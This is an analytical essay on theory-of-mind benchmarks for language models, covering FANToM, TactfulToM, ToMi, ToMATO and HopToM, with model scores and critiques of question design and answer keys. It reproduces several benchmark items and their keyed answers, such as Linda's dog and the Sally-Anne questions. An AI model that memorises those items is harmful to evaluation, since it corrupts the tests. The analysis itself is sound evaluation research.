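Some of TactfulToM's results look like errors in processing or reporting. In the full table of scores, the list and yes-or-no columns for answerability are identical for all 12 combinations of model and prompt in all five classes. Two different formats could not agree this closely by chance. For social evasion, the scores in both columns are consistent with 58 questions, the number of lists, whereas the yes-or-no scores for information accessibility are consistent with 154. The list scores were probably copied into the yes-or-no column. If so, the real yes-or-no scores for answerability are missing.

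The percentages for emotional soothing are consistent with nine accessibility lists and eleven answerability lists. In every other class the two numbers are equal, so Liu and colleagues may have applied their rule against accessibility questions about emotions to only some of the emotional soothing conversations.

The multiple-choice justification scores for the same class are stranger, with all four OpenAI results at 0% and all eight results for other companies' models at 100%. Models from one company may share a weakness, but a complete split could also come from a mismatch between the options and the answer key. With only seven questions, one such mismatch would explain the whole difference.

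Some scores are too low to reflect guessing. QwQ, an Alibaba model trained to reason at length before answering, gets one of 20 yes-or-no accessibility questions right for emotional soothing, while guessing would get about ten right. It also gets none of the seven multiple-choice fact questions about the real reason right, although most models get at least six. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gets half of those fact questions right for social evasion and for confidence enhancement, while GPT-4o gets all of them.

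Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's reasoning models unexpectedly did worse than GPT-4o. Missing or unreadable replies could produce this result, for example if a model reached a length limit before answering. Until someone counts the unusable replies, the result is weak evidence that extra reasoning made these models worse at understanding white lies.

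## Fact, answerability and information-accessibility questions

FANToM's simplest question about Linda's dog is what breed it is. A model can answer it just by finding the sentence that mentions a golden retriever, without tracking that Kailey had gone for coffee at the time. Two other question types are about who knows the breed. Researchers can compare a model's answers to all three types to try to tell a reading mistake from a mistake about who knows what.

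### The templates

The model sees the conversation with every question. Kim and colleagues then add the following.

| Question type | Added to the conversation | What the model must answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Nothing | What is the breed of Linda's dog? | A golden retriever |
| Information accessibility | The fact question and its answer | "List all the characters who know this information" | Linda, David, Sally |
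| Answerability | The fact question without its answer | "List all the characters who know the correct answer to this question" | Linda, David, Sally |

In the yes-or-no versions, the model answers for one character at a time, as in "Does David know the correct answer to this question?"

Kim and colleagues count one reasoning step for accessibility questions and two for answerability questions, which also require the model to find the breed. Kailey's absence affects both in the same way. So if a model does well on accessibility and badly on answerability, it probably has trouble finding the fact, or finding it while keeping track of who was present. If it names the breed correctly but lists Kailey among those who know it, it found the fact and failed to account for her absence.

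The subtraction is only approximate. The words "golden retriever" in an accessibility question also help the model find the moment when the breed came up. When a question omits the answer, the model may infer one that differs from the key.

In one of FANToM's published examples, Anna says while Gina is away that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. After Gina comes back, Anna says that upbeat songs get her going. The fact question is how Anna motivated herself when faced with difficult workouts, and the answer key lists the reminders. A model that thinks the answer is the songs will say that Gina knows the correct answer, because she heard about the songs. It gets the answerability question wrong even though it tracked correctly when Gina was present. The accessibility question prevents this mistake because it includes the answer.

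### GPT-4 and its contemporaries in 2023

The scores below are percentages for models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Kim and colleagues gave the models only the part of the conversation around the absence.

| Model | Accessibility, yes or no | Answerability, yes or no | Accessibility, list | Answerability, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tested in June | 90.3 | 85.9 | 36.4 | 37.8 |
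| GPT-4, tested in October | 91.5 | 75.7 | 21.9 | 36.3 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 64.2 | 43.9 | 40.0 |
| InstructGPT | 78.4 | 67.0 | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Llama-2 | 80.4 | 61.4 | 17.1 | 25.3 |

The yes-or-no scores follow the expected order, with answerability 4 to 19 points lower. Three smaller Google models show the opposite order, but this probably means little because their scores are so close to chance.

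The list scores have no consistent order. Kim and colleagues suggest that models did too badly on lists for any meaningful pattern to appear. That explanation is hard to accept for InstructGPT, which got 56% of the answerability lists right, far above chance, and scored 22 points lower when the question included the answer. With about 700 lists of each type, that gap is too large to be noise. Models may treat a fact stated in the question as something everybody knows, and so list everybody. This would fit the most common error on lists, which was to include characters who did not know the information. On yes-or-no questions, models were more likely to say that a character did not know something.

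A longer text should make the fact harder to find and so lower answerability scores more than accessibility scores. When GPT-4 received the whole conversation in June, its answerability score fell by 8 points and its accessibility score by only 2. In October, though, both fell by 6 or 7 points, and Llama-2's accessibility score fell more than its answerability score. Having to find the fact evidently explains only part of the difference between the two question types.

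GPT-4's all-correct score was 12.3%, or 26.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 87.5% for humans. Its answers to the accessibility and answerability questions agreed for at most 73% of characters. For the others, it gave pairs of answers like "Kailey doesn't know that Linda has a golden retriever" and "Kailey knows the correct answer to the question about the breed". Some of these pairs may be compatible, for example if one answer about Gina referred to the songs and the other to the reminders.

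A model that Kim and colleagues trained on part of FANToM did better, with an all-correct score of 53.7% on topics it had not seen in training. They present this as a failure of coherence, because the model came close to human scores on individual question types but fell well short on whole sets. Their figures can also be read as showing that the model's answers were fairly consistent across question types, but that in almost half of the sets it was wrong about who knew what or made a mistake in a list. It got every accessibility question right in 54.4% of sets, so in nearly all of those it also got everything else right. Training may also have taught it regularities of the templates, so its score is weak evidence about models that have never seen the benchmark.

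Kim (2023), FANToM's lead author, also argues in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, a summary for general readers, that some of the models' successes on belief questions were illusory. His evidence is that models did much better on multiple-choice belief questions than on list questions, which he treats as prerequisites for belief questions. But to say what Kailey believes, a model only has to work out what Kailey heard. It can be wrong about David and still answer correctly. The real prerequisite is the yes-or-no question about Kailey, and GPT-4 did well on yes-or-no questions.

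### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compares models trained to reason at length with models that answer more directly, on several benchmarks. The reasoning models had their largest advantage on FANToM, though GPT-4o sometimes came close to them. The suggested explanation is that a model scores only if it answers all the questions of a type correctly, which penalizes inconsistent answers especially heavily. Nobody tested that explanation, and small models trained to imitate larger reasoning models did badly on FANToM for unclear reasons.

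Lukas Frei published a rerun of FANToM in a 2026 online forum post. To save time and money, he used 174 question sets, a fifth of the total. He chose them to keep the original mix of conversation lengths, belief questions, and information that a character had or had not heard. He replaced the original grading programs with a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, because the programs could misjudge free-form answers.

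OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached an all-correct score of 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Frei compares these scores with GPT-4's 12.3% in 2023. If the newer models reasoned before answering, the fairer comparison is with the 26.6% that GPT-4 reached with chain-of-thought prompting, though the improvement is still large.

The gap to humans is less certain. All four models scored below the human 87.5%, and they were also clearly behind on answerability and accessibility. But with 174 sets, GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 74%, which slightly overlaps the plausible range for humans, who answered 32 sets. The models also had to answer yes-or-no questions that the humans never saw. No whole number of sets out of 174 gives 67.4%, so Frei may have dropped a couple of sets or averaged several runs. The scores come from one person's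 rerun of a sample with changed grading, so they indicate roughly how capable these models are but not how they would score on the original test.

Scores are lower on the harder version of the test in *ABACUS* (2026). It pairs two questions about the same participant, one about something the participant knows and one about something they don't, and counts a pair only if both answers are right. Always answering "yes" gets no pairs right, and guessing at random gets about a quarter. Kimi K3, at its highest reasoning setting, got about 50% of the accessibility pairs and 52% of the answerability pairs. Only the answerability questions required it to find the fact itself, and it did no worse on them, which suggests that finding the fact was no longer its main difficulty. In 35% of cases, it got all six answers right across the accessibility, answerability and belief pairs. This is a custom measure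 on 100 pairs of each type, so it can't be compared directly with the official all-correct score.

### Two ways of getting it wrong, and one bad question

Frei describes two main types of error. In the first, a model ignores a character's absence from part of a conversation. In one conversation, Josue tells the others about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador and how it changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins later and describes a different life-changing experience. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about Josue's time in Ecuador because Josue had told the group. Models made this error most often on list questions in 2023.

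In the second, a model doesn't count someone as knowing something unless the conversation confirms it. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash was present throughout, but GPT-5.5 was too cautious to count him as knowing the information. Frei found that this caution persistently led models to leave people out of lists.

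Most of the models tested in 2023 had already moved in this direction when they reasoned step by step. Longer reasoning may lead a model to look for proof that each character took in what was said, and small talk rarely contains any.

Frei also found a faulty item. In the story, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was not there when he explained it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to take her for Elena, and as Frei says, this answer is not obviously wrong.

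The prompts that Kim and colleagues used to write the conversations may explain how this happened. Whenever a character joined, they told the model that the character "comes back after leaving the conversation". If they used the same prompt for someone joining for the first time, the newcomer would say "I'm back", and the model could reasonably have written Collin's lines as if she were the last person who left. Similarly, in another published example, Alec announces that he is back, but the excerpt never shows him leaving. The answer key marks him as not knowing which funds Hazel invests in, although a reader could suppose that he was there when she talked about them.

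A reader of Frei's post argued that such cases undermine his explanation of the errors. The benchmark assumes one correct account of who took part in the conversation, but a model may have followed a different account, organised around who people seem to be rather than who heard what. Its answer would then follow consistently from that account and would not show a failure to keep track of beliefs. The reader added that this does not make the model right. Frei agreed that the two explanations compete, and suggested that benchmarks should also evaluate the reasoning behind an answer to reveal any different but equally valid account.

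The objection is convincing for Nina but much less so for Nathaniel, who joined after the story about Ecuador and said nothing to suggest that he had heard it. Frei does not count how many of the remaining errors are like Nina's. Reading the model's reasoning would help, but a simpler check is to ask who was present when Collin explained the tradition. A model that answers "Collin and Elena" and then says that Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition has probably noticed the mix-up.

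### When the question already contains the answer

Liu and colleagues include a question of this kind in TactfulToM. Their fact questions have the form "Who discussed X?", where X is the real reason for the lie or the truth. The answerability question repeats the fact question and then asks who knows the precise correct answer to it. For Jamey's excuse, the repeated question would be something like "Who discussed that Jamey wants to decline politely without making Pearl feel bad?" That wording already contains the real reason, so the model only has to find who discussed it. Comparing answerability with accessibility therefore no longer shows how much harder the task becomes when the model has to find the information.

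The scores in the table reflect this. They add up the list results for the five classes of white lie. The totals assume 140 accessibility questions and 142 answerability questions, because those are the numbers that fit the published percentages. All the models answered without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Accessibility lists | Answerability lists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 76% |
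| GPT-4o | 42% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 56% |
| o1 | 37% | 41% |
| o3-mini | 30% | 53% |
| QwQ | 26% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 | 25% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3 | 22% | 28% |

These models, from 2024 and early 2025, all did better on answerability questions than on information-accessibility questions. Kim and colleagues predicted the opposite order for FANToM. For lies that hide a mistake, GPT-4o got 17 of 27 answerability lists right and 5 of 27 accessibility lists.

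The word "discussed" probably explains this. The answer key counts anyone who took part in discussing the real reason as knowing it, and the answerability question directs the model to who took part. The accessibility question only uses the word "know", so the model has to decide what knowing requires. A model could therefore say that Marithza took part in the discussion but hesitate to say that she knows the reason, which Jamey never fully told her.

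The fact questions support this explanation. In multiple choice, GPT-4o correctly identified who had discussed the real reason in 83 of 84 conversations, but it often failed to produce the correct list of people who knew it. Listing people is harder than choosing from a few options, which explains some of the drop. It doesn't explain the difference between the two columns in the table, because both use lists.

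Humans scored 89.5% on accessibility and 88.3% on answerability. These figures probably include partial credit, so they can't be compared with the models' scores, but they are nearly equal, which suggests that people saw little difference between having discussed something and knowing it.

### Is being present the same as knowing?

In both benchmarks, a person counts as knowing something if and only if they were present when someone said it. In ordinary life, presence is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing.

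Being present when something is said is not sufficient for knowing it, because people miss things others say in front of them. David could have been reading a message when Linda mentioned the breed. He could have heard her and forgotten by the time Kailey came back, or thought she was joking. The statement may also be false. Pearl was present when Jamey said he had to work, and she came away with a false belief.

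Presence is also not necessary for knowledge, since people learn things in other ways. If David and Sally had discussed the golden retriever while Linda was getting coffee, an answer key based only on presence would say that Linda did not know the breed of her own dog. Even if the characters are strangers who know nothing about each other, they still know about themselves. Kailey could also have seen a photograph of the dog, or guessed the breed from a remark about golden fur.

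These possibilities could be used to defend GPT-5.5, but the human results count against that defence. Nothing in the conversation proves that Cash was listening to Tatianna, and requiring proof before crediting him with knowledge is a stricter standard than the benchmark's, though perhaps a defensible one. However, Kim and colleagues gave their student volunteers the same instructions as the models, with no rule about presence, and the students got 90.6% of both types of list entirely right. People evidently assume that someone who takes part in a conversation knows what the others have just said, unless there is a sign to the contrary, so Tatianna's listeners would be surprised if Cash asked a minute later whether she had ever faced any difficulties.

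A model that doesn't make this assumption misreads an ordinary question, even if its answer is philosophically defensible. This differs from Claude's mistake, which was to credit Nathaniel with information he had no way of getting, whereas GPT-5.5 may have correctly registered that Cash was there and set too high a bar for "know". An accessibility score counts both errors the same way. To separate them, a test could ask both who was present and who knows, or state in the instructions that characters hear and remember everything said in front of them.

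### Tracking knowledge without being asked

Accessibility and answerability questions are also limited because their wording, such as "List all the characters who know this information", prompts the model to consider what each character knows. Models seldom get such a hint in ordinary use. Someone who asks an assistant to write to Kailey about Linda's dog is unlikely to add that Kailey has not heard about the breed.

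Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, test whether models take a character's knowledge into account without this hint. In one of their 500 short stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus in a park. The narrator reveals that Rufus has stopped in the bushes beside someone who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark can't see any of this. He calls the dog and gets no response. The question is whether he will next look for Rufus or call 911. Mark has no reason to call 911, because only the reader knows about the injured person.

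Humans chose the right action 92% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best among the models with 69%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 66%. GPT-5.4 scored 61%, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5, which scored 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest. Reasoning models had their largest advantage on FANToM, where the question directs attention to what people know. Longer reasoning may be of little use when it addresses the wrong problem.

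In the second task, models read 1,000 longer stories and decide whether each one makes sense. Half of them contain a plot hole, in which a character acts on something they could not have known. Humans classified 76% of the stories correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 68% and GPT-5.4 60%. GPT-5.4 recognised 93% of the sound stories but only 27% of the flawed ones.

Yang and colleagues use a broader idea of access to information than either conversation benchmark. They call knowledge implausible if a character could not have gained it through their location, social position or personal experience. For example, a character who addresses a stranger by name knows too much, even when the two are face to face. A model therefore needs some general understanding of how people find things out, not just a record of who entered and left.

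The most informative result is that accuracy on the next-action task rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points when Yang and colleagues told models to pay attention to what the characters knew. With this instruction, the best model reached 85%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models do not yet understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. But a model without this understanding could not have gained so much from a reminder, so at least some of the models seem to have it and use it only when prompted.

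The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions for each task, and GPT-5 drafted the questions before human annotators corrected them. Using fiction may also mislead models. An injured person in the bushes is bound to matter to the plot, so a model may predict where the story is going instead of what Mark would do. The two human readers seldom made this mistake. If the milder conclusion is right, a model's score on accessibility questions is closer to an upper limit on how well it tracks other people's knowledge than to a measure of how often it does so without being asked.

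## Belief questions

Belief questions are about what breed Kailey thinks Linda's dog is. A model has to work out what she believes as well as whether she knows the breed, which is the subject of accessibility and answerability questions. Belief questions are the type closest to the original story of Sally and the marble.

### Memory and reality questions

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, used templates to write short stories in which a character has a true belief about where an object is, a false belief about where it is, or a false belief about what somebody else believes. An earlier dataset had counted a task as solved if the model answered one question correctly. Nematzadeh and colleagues instead used four types of question: first-order belief, second-order belief, memory and reality.

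ToMi, which Le, Boureau and Nickel published a year later, has the same four types of question and adds irrelevant characters and sentences to the stories. *TimeToM* (2024) lists ToMi's questions for a story about celery. The equivalent questions about Sally's marble would be as follows.

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Where is the marble really? | Box |
| Memory | Where was the marble at the beginning? | Basket |
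| First-order | Where will Sally look for the marble? | Basket |
| First-order | Where will Anne look for the marble? | Box |
| Second-order | Where does Sally think Anne will look? | Basket |
| Second-order | Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Basket |

The reality and memory questions are controls. A model that answers that Sally will look in the basket may have worked out what she saw, or it may have missed the sentence in which Anne moves the marble. If it missed that sentence, it will also get the reality question wrong by saying that the marble is still in the basket.

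Suppose the model answers that Sally will look in the box. If it also gets the memory question wrong, it may have lost track of where the marble started. If it gets both control questions right, it has correctly tracked where the marble was and where it is now, and its mistake is about what Sally believes.

The controls don't rule out every shortcut. A model that answered "box" whenever a question contained the word "really" and "basket" otherwise would get five of the six questions right, including both second-order ones. It would miss only the question about Anne's true belief, so a test needs questions about true beliefs as well as false ones.

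*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMi's stories contain only six types of sentence, each with fixed wording, and that the answer key was wrong for some second-order questions. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) makes the memory control harder by including questions about any earlier state, so remembering only the first and last locations is no longer enough. It also calls a question "interesting" only if the answer depends on which character the question is about. "Where will Sally look?" is interesting because the answer for Anne is different.

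### Two answers to the same question in FANToM

To write a belief question, Kim and colleagues start from a fact question, such as "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" They first give GPT-4 this question with the part of the conversation that Kailey missed, and it answers that Linda has a golden retriever. They then ask it again with only the part that Kailey joined in, and it answers that there is no information about the breed.

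GPT-4 then rewrites the question and both answers so that they are about Kailey. The question becomes "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" The all-knowing answer is that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever. The correct answer, from Kailey's point of view, is that she does not know the breed.

In FANToM's belief questions, a character may know nothing about a subject, know only part of it, or be wrong about it. In the conversation about workouts, for example, the correct answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs, because that is all Gina heard Anna say about her motivation. This belief isn't really false, since Anna did say it about herself, but it leaves out what Gina missed.

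Given two options, InstructGPT chose the correct answer only 17.7% of the time and the all-knowing answer the rest of the time. GPT-4 scored 73.3% in June 2023, or 80.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, and humans scored 93.8%.

A score as far below chance as InstructGPT's suggests that the model consistently makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in free-form answers. InstructGPT matched the answer key more closely than Llama-2 or Mistral on the fact questions but did worse than both on the belief questions. The researchers conclude that models tend to repeat the answer to the fact question when they should leave it out.

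### Four ways to describe a belief about a belief

Liu and colleagues use a more formal method to write the options for TactfulToM's second-order questions. Bel_Z(p) means "Z believes p", and ¬Bel_Z(p) means "Z is unaware of p, or does not believe it". With two characters, X and Y, this gives four possible statements about what X thinks Y believes.

In the conversation about the restaurant, X is Jamey, Y is Pearl, and p is the claim that the restaurant is too expensive for Jamey, which is a simplified version of his real reason. The first statement in the table is correct because Jamey mentioned the cost of such places only while Pearl was away.

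| Form | In plain words | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bel_X(¬Bel_Y(p)) | Jamey thinks Pearl is unaware that the restaurant is too expensive for him | Nothing |
| Bel_X(Bel_Y(p)) | Jamey thinks Pearl thinks the restaurant is too expensive for him | Pearl's belief: it credits Pearl with information from the missed conversation |
| ¬Bel_X(¬Bel_Y(p)) | Jamey is unaware that Pearl is unaware that the restaurant is too expensive for him | Jamey's belief: it overlooks that he knows Pearl was away |
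| ¬Bel_X(Bel_Y(p)) | Jamey is unaware that Pearl thinks the restaurant is too expensive for him | Both |

A model's wrong answers can therefore show which part of the reasoning failed. A model that keeps choosing the second statement has probably lost track of what Pearl heard, while one that keeps choosing the third has probably tracked Pearl's position but not Jamey's view of it.

The correct form depends on which characters the question is about. Marithza was there when Jamey talked about the cost, so the correct form for this pair would be Bel_X(Bel_Y(p)). The published template covers only the liar's view of the target, where the correct form would always be the first one in the table. But judging by the scores, each level 3 conversation has about nine second-order questions, so the benchmark evidently includes other pairs of characters.

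### Being unaware and disbelieving

The symbol ¬Bel covers both having no belief about a claim and believing that the claim is false. Suppose that, in a level 1 version of the story, Jamey tells Donyae that he is free at the weekend. Before Jamey makes his excuse, Pearl has no belief about whether he is free. Afterwards, Pearl believes that he is not free and wishes him luck with work. ¬Bel is true of Pearl both before and after the lie, because Pearl never believes that Jamey is free.

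A model could correctly choose "Jamey thinks Pearl is unaware that he is free" without noticing that Jamey told Pearl anything about his weekend. The options would need to include a false belief, such as "Jamey thinks Pearl thinks he has to work", to test whether the model understands the lie's effect.

The double meaning also causes a problem for the last statement in the table. If ¬Bel means "does not believe", the statement becomes "Jamey does not believe that Pearl thinks the restaurant is too expensive for him". That is true, because Jamey thinks Pearl has no idea. The statement is false only if ¬Bel means "is unaware that", which implies that Pearl does think so.

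The same thing happens when Bel_X(Bel_Y(p)) is correct. If Jamey thinks Marithza believes something, and his beliefs are consistent, he does not also think that she fails to believe it. The option that is supposed to get both characters wrong is then logically true as well. The four forms are logically distinct, as Liu and colleagues say, but two of them can be true at once. A model that treats "unaware" as "does not believe" could therefore choose a wrong option for a defensible reason. The lie-ability questions use the same four forms as answer options.

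### Are second-order questions harder?

In FANToM, models usually scored higher on second-order questions, such as what David thinks Kailey believes, than on first-order questions, such as what Kailey believes, although one would expect second-order questions to be harder. This was true in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and prompt that Kim and colleagues compared. The exceptions were ChatGPT and InstructGPT with chain-of-thought prompting. Kim and colleagues note that ToMi had produced a similar result.

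They also split the second-order questions into two kinds. Cyclic questions are about what one character thinks a second believes about the first, as in "What does Linda think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" Acyclic questions bring in a third character, as in "What does David think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" The table gives some of the percentages.

| Model | First-order | Second-order, cyclic | Second-order, acyclic |
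|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4, June, step by step | 65.9 | 69.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, October | 49.1 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| ChatGPT | 21.2 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 47.8 | 44.9 | 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 15.4 | 23.2 | 15.6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that cyclic questions are easier because they involve fewer characters to track. Without step-by-step reasoning, six of the seven models did better on cyclic questions, but three of the six did so by less than one percentage point. The published averages imply about 350 questions of each kind, so a score near 65% has a margin of error of about five points. The evidence for a general difference is therefore weak, although InstructGPT and Mistral showed larger gaps. Chain-of-thought prompting helped more on the acyclic questions for five of the seven models.

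These scores also seem to come from the free answers, which an unreliable program graded. The model Falcon, with chain-of-thought prompting, got the highest second-order score, 76.3%. But Falcon did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, and its free answers shared few words with the correct ones, so its high score is probably due to the unreliable grading.

Still, FANToM's second-order questions might not be harder than its first-order ones. David was there when Kailey left and when she came back, so he knows that she missed the conversation about the dog. His view of what she believes is the same as an attentive reader's. A model can therefore ignore "What does David think about", work out what Kailey believes, and get the right answer.

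This explains why the questions are no harder, but not why they would be easier. The phrase "Kailey's belief" may lead the model to account for a possible difference between her belief and the facts, while "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" reads more like a request for a breed. This explanation would fit the finding by Yang and colleagues that models did better when instructed to pay attention to what characters knew, but nobody has tested it on FANToM.

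### Counting events instead of layers

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different measure of difficulty, called effective order. It counts the separate events a reader needs to work out each layer of belief, starting with the outermost character.

The question "Where does Anne think Sally will look for the marble?" has an effective order of two because the reader needs two events to answer it. Anne believes the marble is in the box because she moved it there. She believes Sally thinks it is in the basket because Sally put it there earlier, with Anne present.

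The question "Where does Sally think Anne will look?" has two layers of belief, but its effective order is only one, because Sally's belief and her view of Anne's belief both come from Sally putting the marble in the basket.

By this measure, only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi and 6.6% of those in the benchmark from *Explore Theory of Mind* require two separate events. Hi-ToM has questions with up to four layers, but only 3 of its 120 fourth-order questions require four events.

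You et al. also wrote HopToM, a benchmark in which every layer of the main questions depends on a separate event. When they answered directly, four recent models averaged 73.5% on first-order questions, 44.6% on second-order and 20.0% on fourth-order. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, scored 92.0%, 62.0% and 32.5%. A second layer can evidently make a question much harder if it requires separate information.

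People also did poorly on the fourth- and fifth-order questions, scoring about 9% on the two orders combined. They read only three stories and could not reread them while answering, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models'.

Part of the models' difficulty seems to be combining information they can already find. When GPT-6 Sol only listed the events and who was aware of them, and a program worked out the answers from the list, accuracy on the fourth-order narrative questions was 76%. When GPT-6 Sol answered the same questions by itself with chain-of-thought prompting, its accuracy was 42%.

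Effective order still doesn't account for the shortcut that works for David and Kailey. A model can ignore Anne and work out where Sally will look, even though the question has an effective order of two. In their audit of Hi-ToM's answers, You and colleagues check whether a model could stop after the outer characters or name the object's real location, but not whether it could skip the outermost character.

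### TactfulToM's belief scores

The table combines the multiple-choice belief scores for all five classes of white lie. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 1,704 first- and second-order questions.

| Model | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 | 54% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3 | 46% | 56% |

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 66%. Humans scored 88.16%, which is consistent with 67 correct answers out of 76. The plausible range for the true human rate is at least as wide as 79% to 94%, but all these models from 2024 and early 2025 clearly scored below humans.

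Chain-of-thought prompting raised all four models' scores by 9 to 11 percentage points. These scores are probably better evidence of how step-by-step reasoning affects performance than the list scores, which formatting problems may have lowered.

Second-order questions seem to have been slightly harder than first-order ones here. GPT-4o got about 71% of the second-order questions and about 74% of the first-order ones right, while DeepSeek-V3 got about 63% and 67%. These figures are correct only if the breakdown by falsifiability level uses the step-by-step results, as its totals suggest.

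### Putting the model in a character's place

Liu and colleagues also tried Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes, a method that adds a prefix asking the model to take a character's place. The prefix raised GPT-4o's belief score on TactfulToM only from 61.56% to 63.94%, or by about 40 questions. Similar methods had seemed promising for simpler stories, and *Think Twice* (2023) had reported that perspective-taking improved models' theory of mind.

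Perspective-taking works less well here, possibly because each conversation has several pieces of information and different characters know different ones. Second-order questions, which ask what one character thinks another knows, also make it unclear whose perspective the model should take. If the question is what Jamey thinks Pearl knows, taking Pearl's perspective may show only what Pearl knows, while taking Jamey's still leaves the model to work out Pearl's perspective from there.

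Separate results for first- and second-order questions would help to test this explanation, but Liu and colleagues don't report them. GPT-4o had room for more than this small gain, because the prompt "Let's think step by step" improved its score by more than four times as much.

### False beliefs from hidden thoughts

In *FANToM* and *TactfulToM*, people have different information because someone leaves the conversation. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) creates false beliefs between two speakers who are both present the whole time. Each speaker is a language model playing a character with a goal and a personality. Before speaking, it writes a private thought that the other never sees.

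ToMATO sets the opening words of each character's thoughts. For a first-order question about emotion, one character's thought starts with "I feel". For the matching second-order question, the other character's thought starts with "I think that he/she feels". These thoughts become the correct answers, and the wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation. ToMATO also covers beliefs, intentions, desires and knowledge in this way.

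A false belief arises when the two thoughts disagree. In one example, Bob thinks that Alice feels relieved, but she actually feels frustrated. Knowing who was in the room doesn't help, because Bob heard everything Alice said. The model has to work out how Bob interpreted what he heard.

Hiding the characters' thoughts, goals and personalities from each other made such misunderstandings more common. Human judges found them in 51% of the cases they checked, compared with 30.5% when the characters could see all of this information. The second figure is surprisingly high, so the models playing the characters probably often misread each other even when they could see each other's thoughts.

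Unlike in FANToM, second-order questions were clearly harder. The table gives the scores for questions about beliefs.

| | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, false beliefs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 82.1% | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| Humans | 87.5% | 87.5% | 84.4% |

The human scores don't show the drop between first- and second-order questions that the models' scores do, though they come from only 32 questions per column. Part of the models' difficulty may be that they can't safely ignore the outer character's view. David's view of Kailey is the same as the reader's, but Bob's view of Alice may be wrong. If it is, a model that reports how Alice really feels will choose the wrong answer.

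The correct answer is whatever a language model wrote as a character's thought, so the answer key is less certain than one based on who was present. Shinoda and colleagues kept only questions that both GPT-4o mini and a majority of human annotators considered valid. They warn that the comparison may favour Llama models, since an earlier Llama model wrote the conversations and the thoughts.

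## Comprehension and justification questions

A model can correctly answer that Pearl thinks Jamey has to work at the weekend but fail to identify that Jamey made it up, or identify that he made it up but fail to explain why. Liu and colleagues test for these failures with a comprehension question, "Was what Jamey told Pearl true?", and a justification question, "Why did Jamey say that to Pearl?" Both come from Strange Stories, which Francesca Happé designed to study autistic people.

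### Helen and the encyclopedias

In studies before Happé's *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind* (1994), most autistic people failed false-belief tasks like the Sally-Anne story. A minority passed, sometimes even on second-order questions, but still had trouble in everyday social life. They might have solved the tasks in a way that doesn't work elsewhere. Happé therefore wrote short stories about ordinary situations in which people say things that are not literally true.

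In one story, Helen hopes for a rabbit at Christmas, but her parents give her encyclopedias, and she tells them the books are just what she wanted. The narrator states that she did not want the encyclopedias at all. The participant then has to say whether what Helen said was true and why she said it.

There were 24 stories, two for each of 12 types, including white lies, selfish lies, jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings. The autistic participants and those with intellectual disabilities heard the stories read aloud and could look at the text throughout. If they got "Was it true?" wrong, the experimenter reread the story until they answered correctly or defended their answer sensibly. The experimenter then asked why the character had said it.

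Happé marked an explanation as wrong if it misstated the facts or gave a reason that did not fit the story. Participants who gave several explanations got credit for the best one. She also recorded whether each explanation referred to a mental state. When a boy sees a huge dog and calls it an elephant, both "he's joking" and "the dog is big" are correct, but only "he's joking" refers to his mental state. A second rater, who did not know the participants' diagnoses, scored a sample of the answers and agreed with the original scores 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of story.

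### Why ask both?

A false statement can be many things besides a white lie. The boy who calls the dog an elephant is joking. In another story, Anna breaks her mother's vase and blames the dog, which is a selfish lie. If Helen's brother knew nothing about the rabbit and told a friend that Helen had got just what she wanted, he would simply be mistaken. The answer to "Was it true?" is "no" in all these cases, so the "why" question is needed to test whether someone can tell them apart.

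The "why" question is not enough by itself either. Someone who believes Helen loves encyclopedias could still say she wanted to make her parents happy, since people also express real gratitude for that reason. Their answer to "Was it true?" would reveal the misunderstanding.

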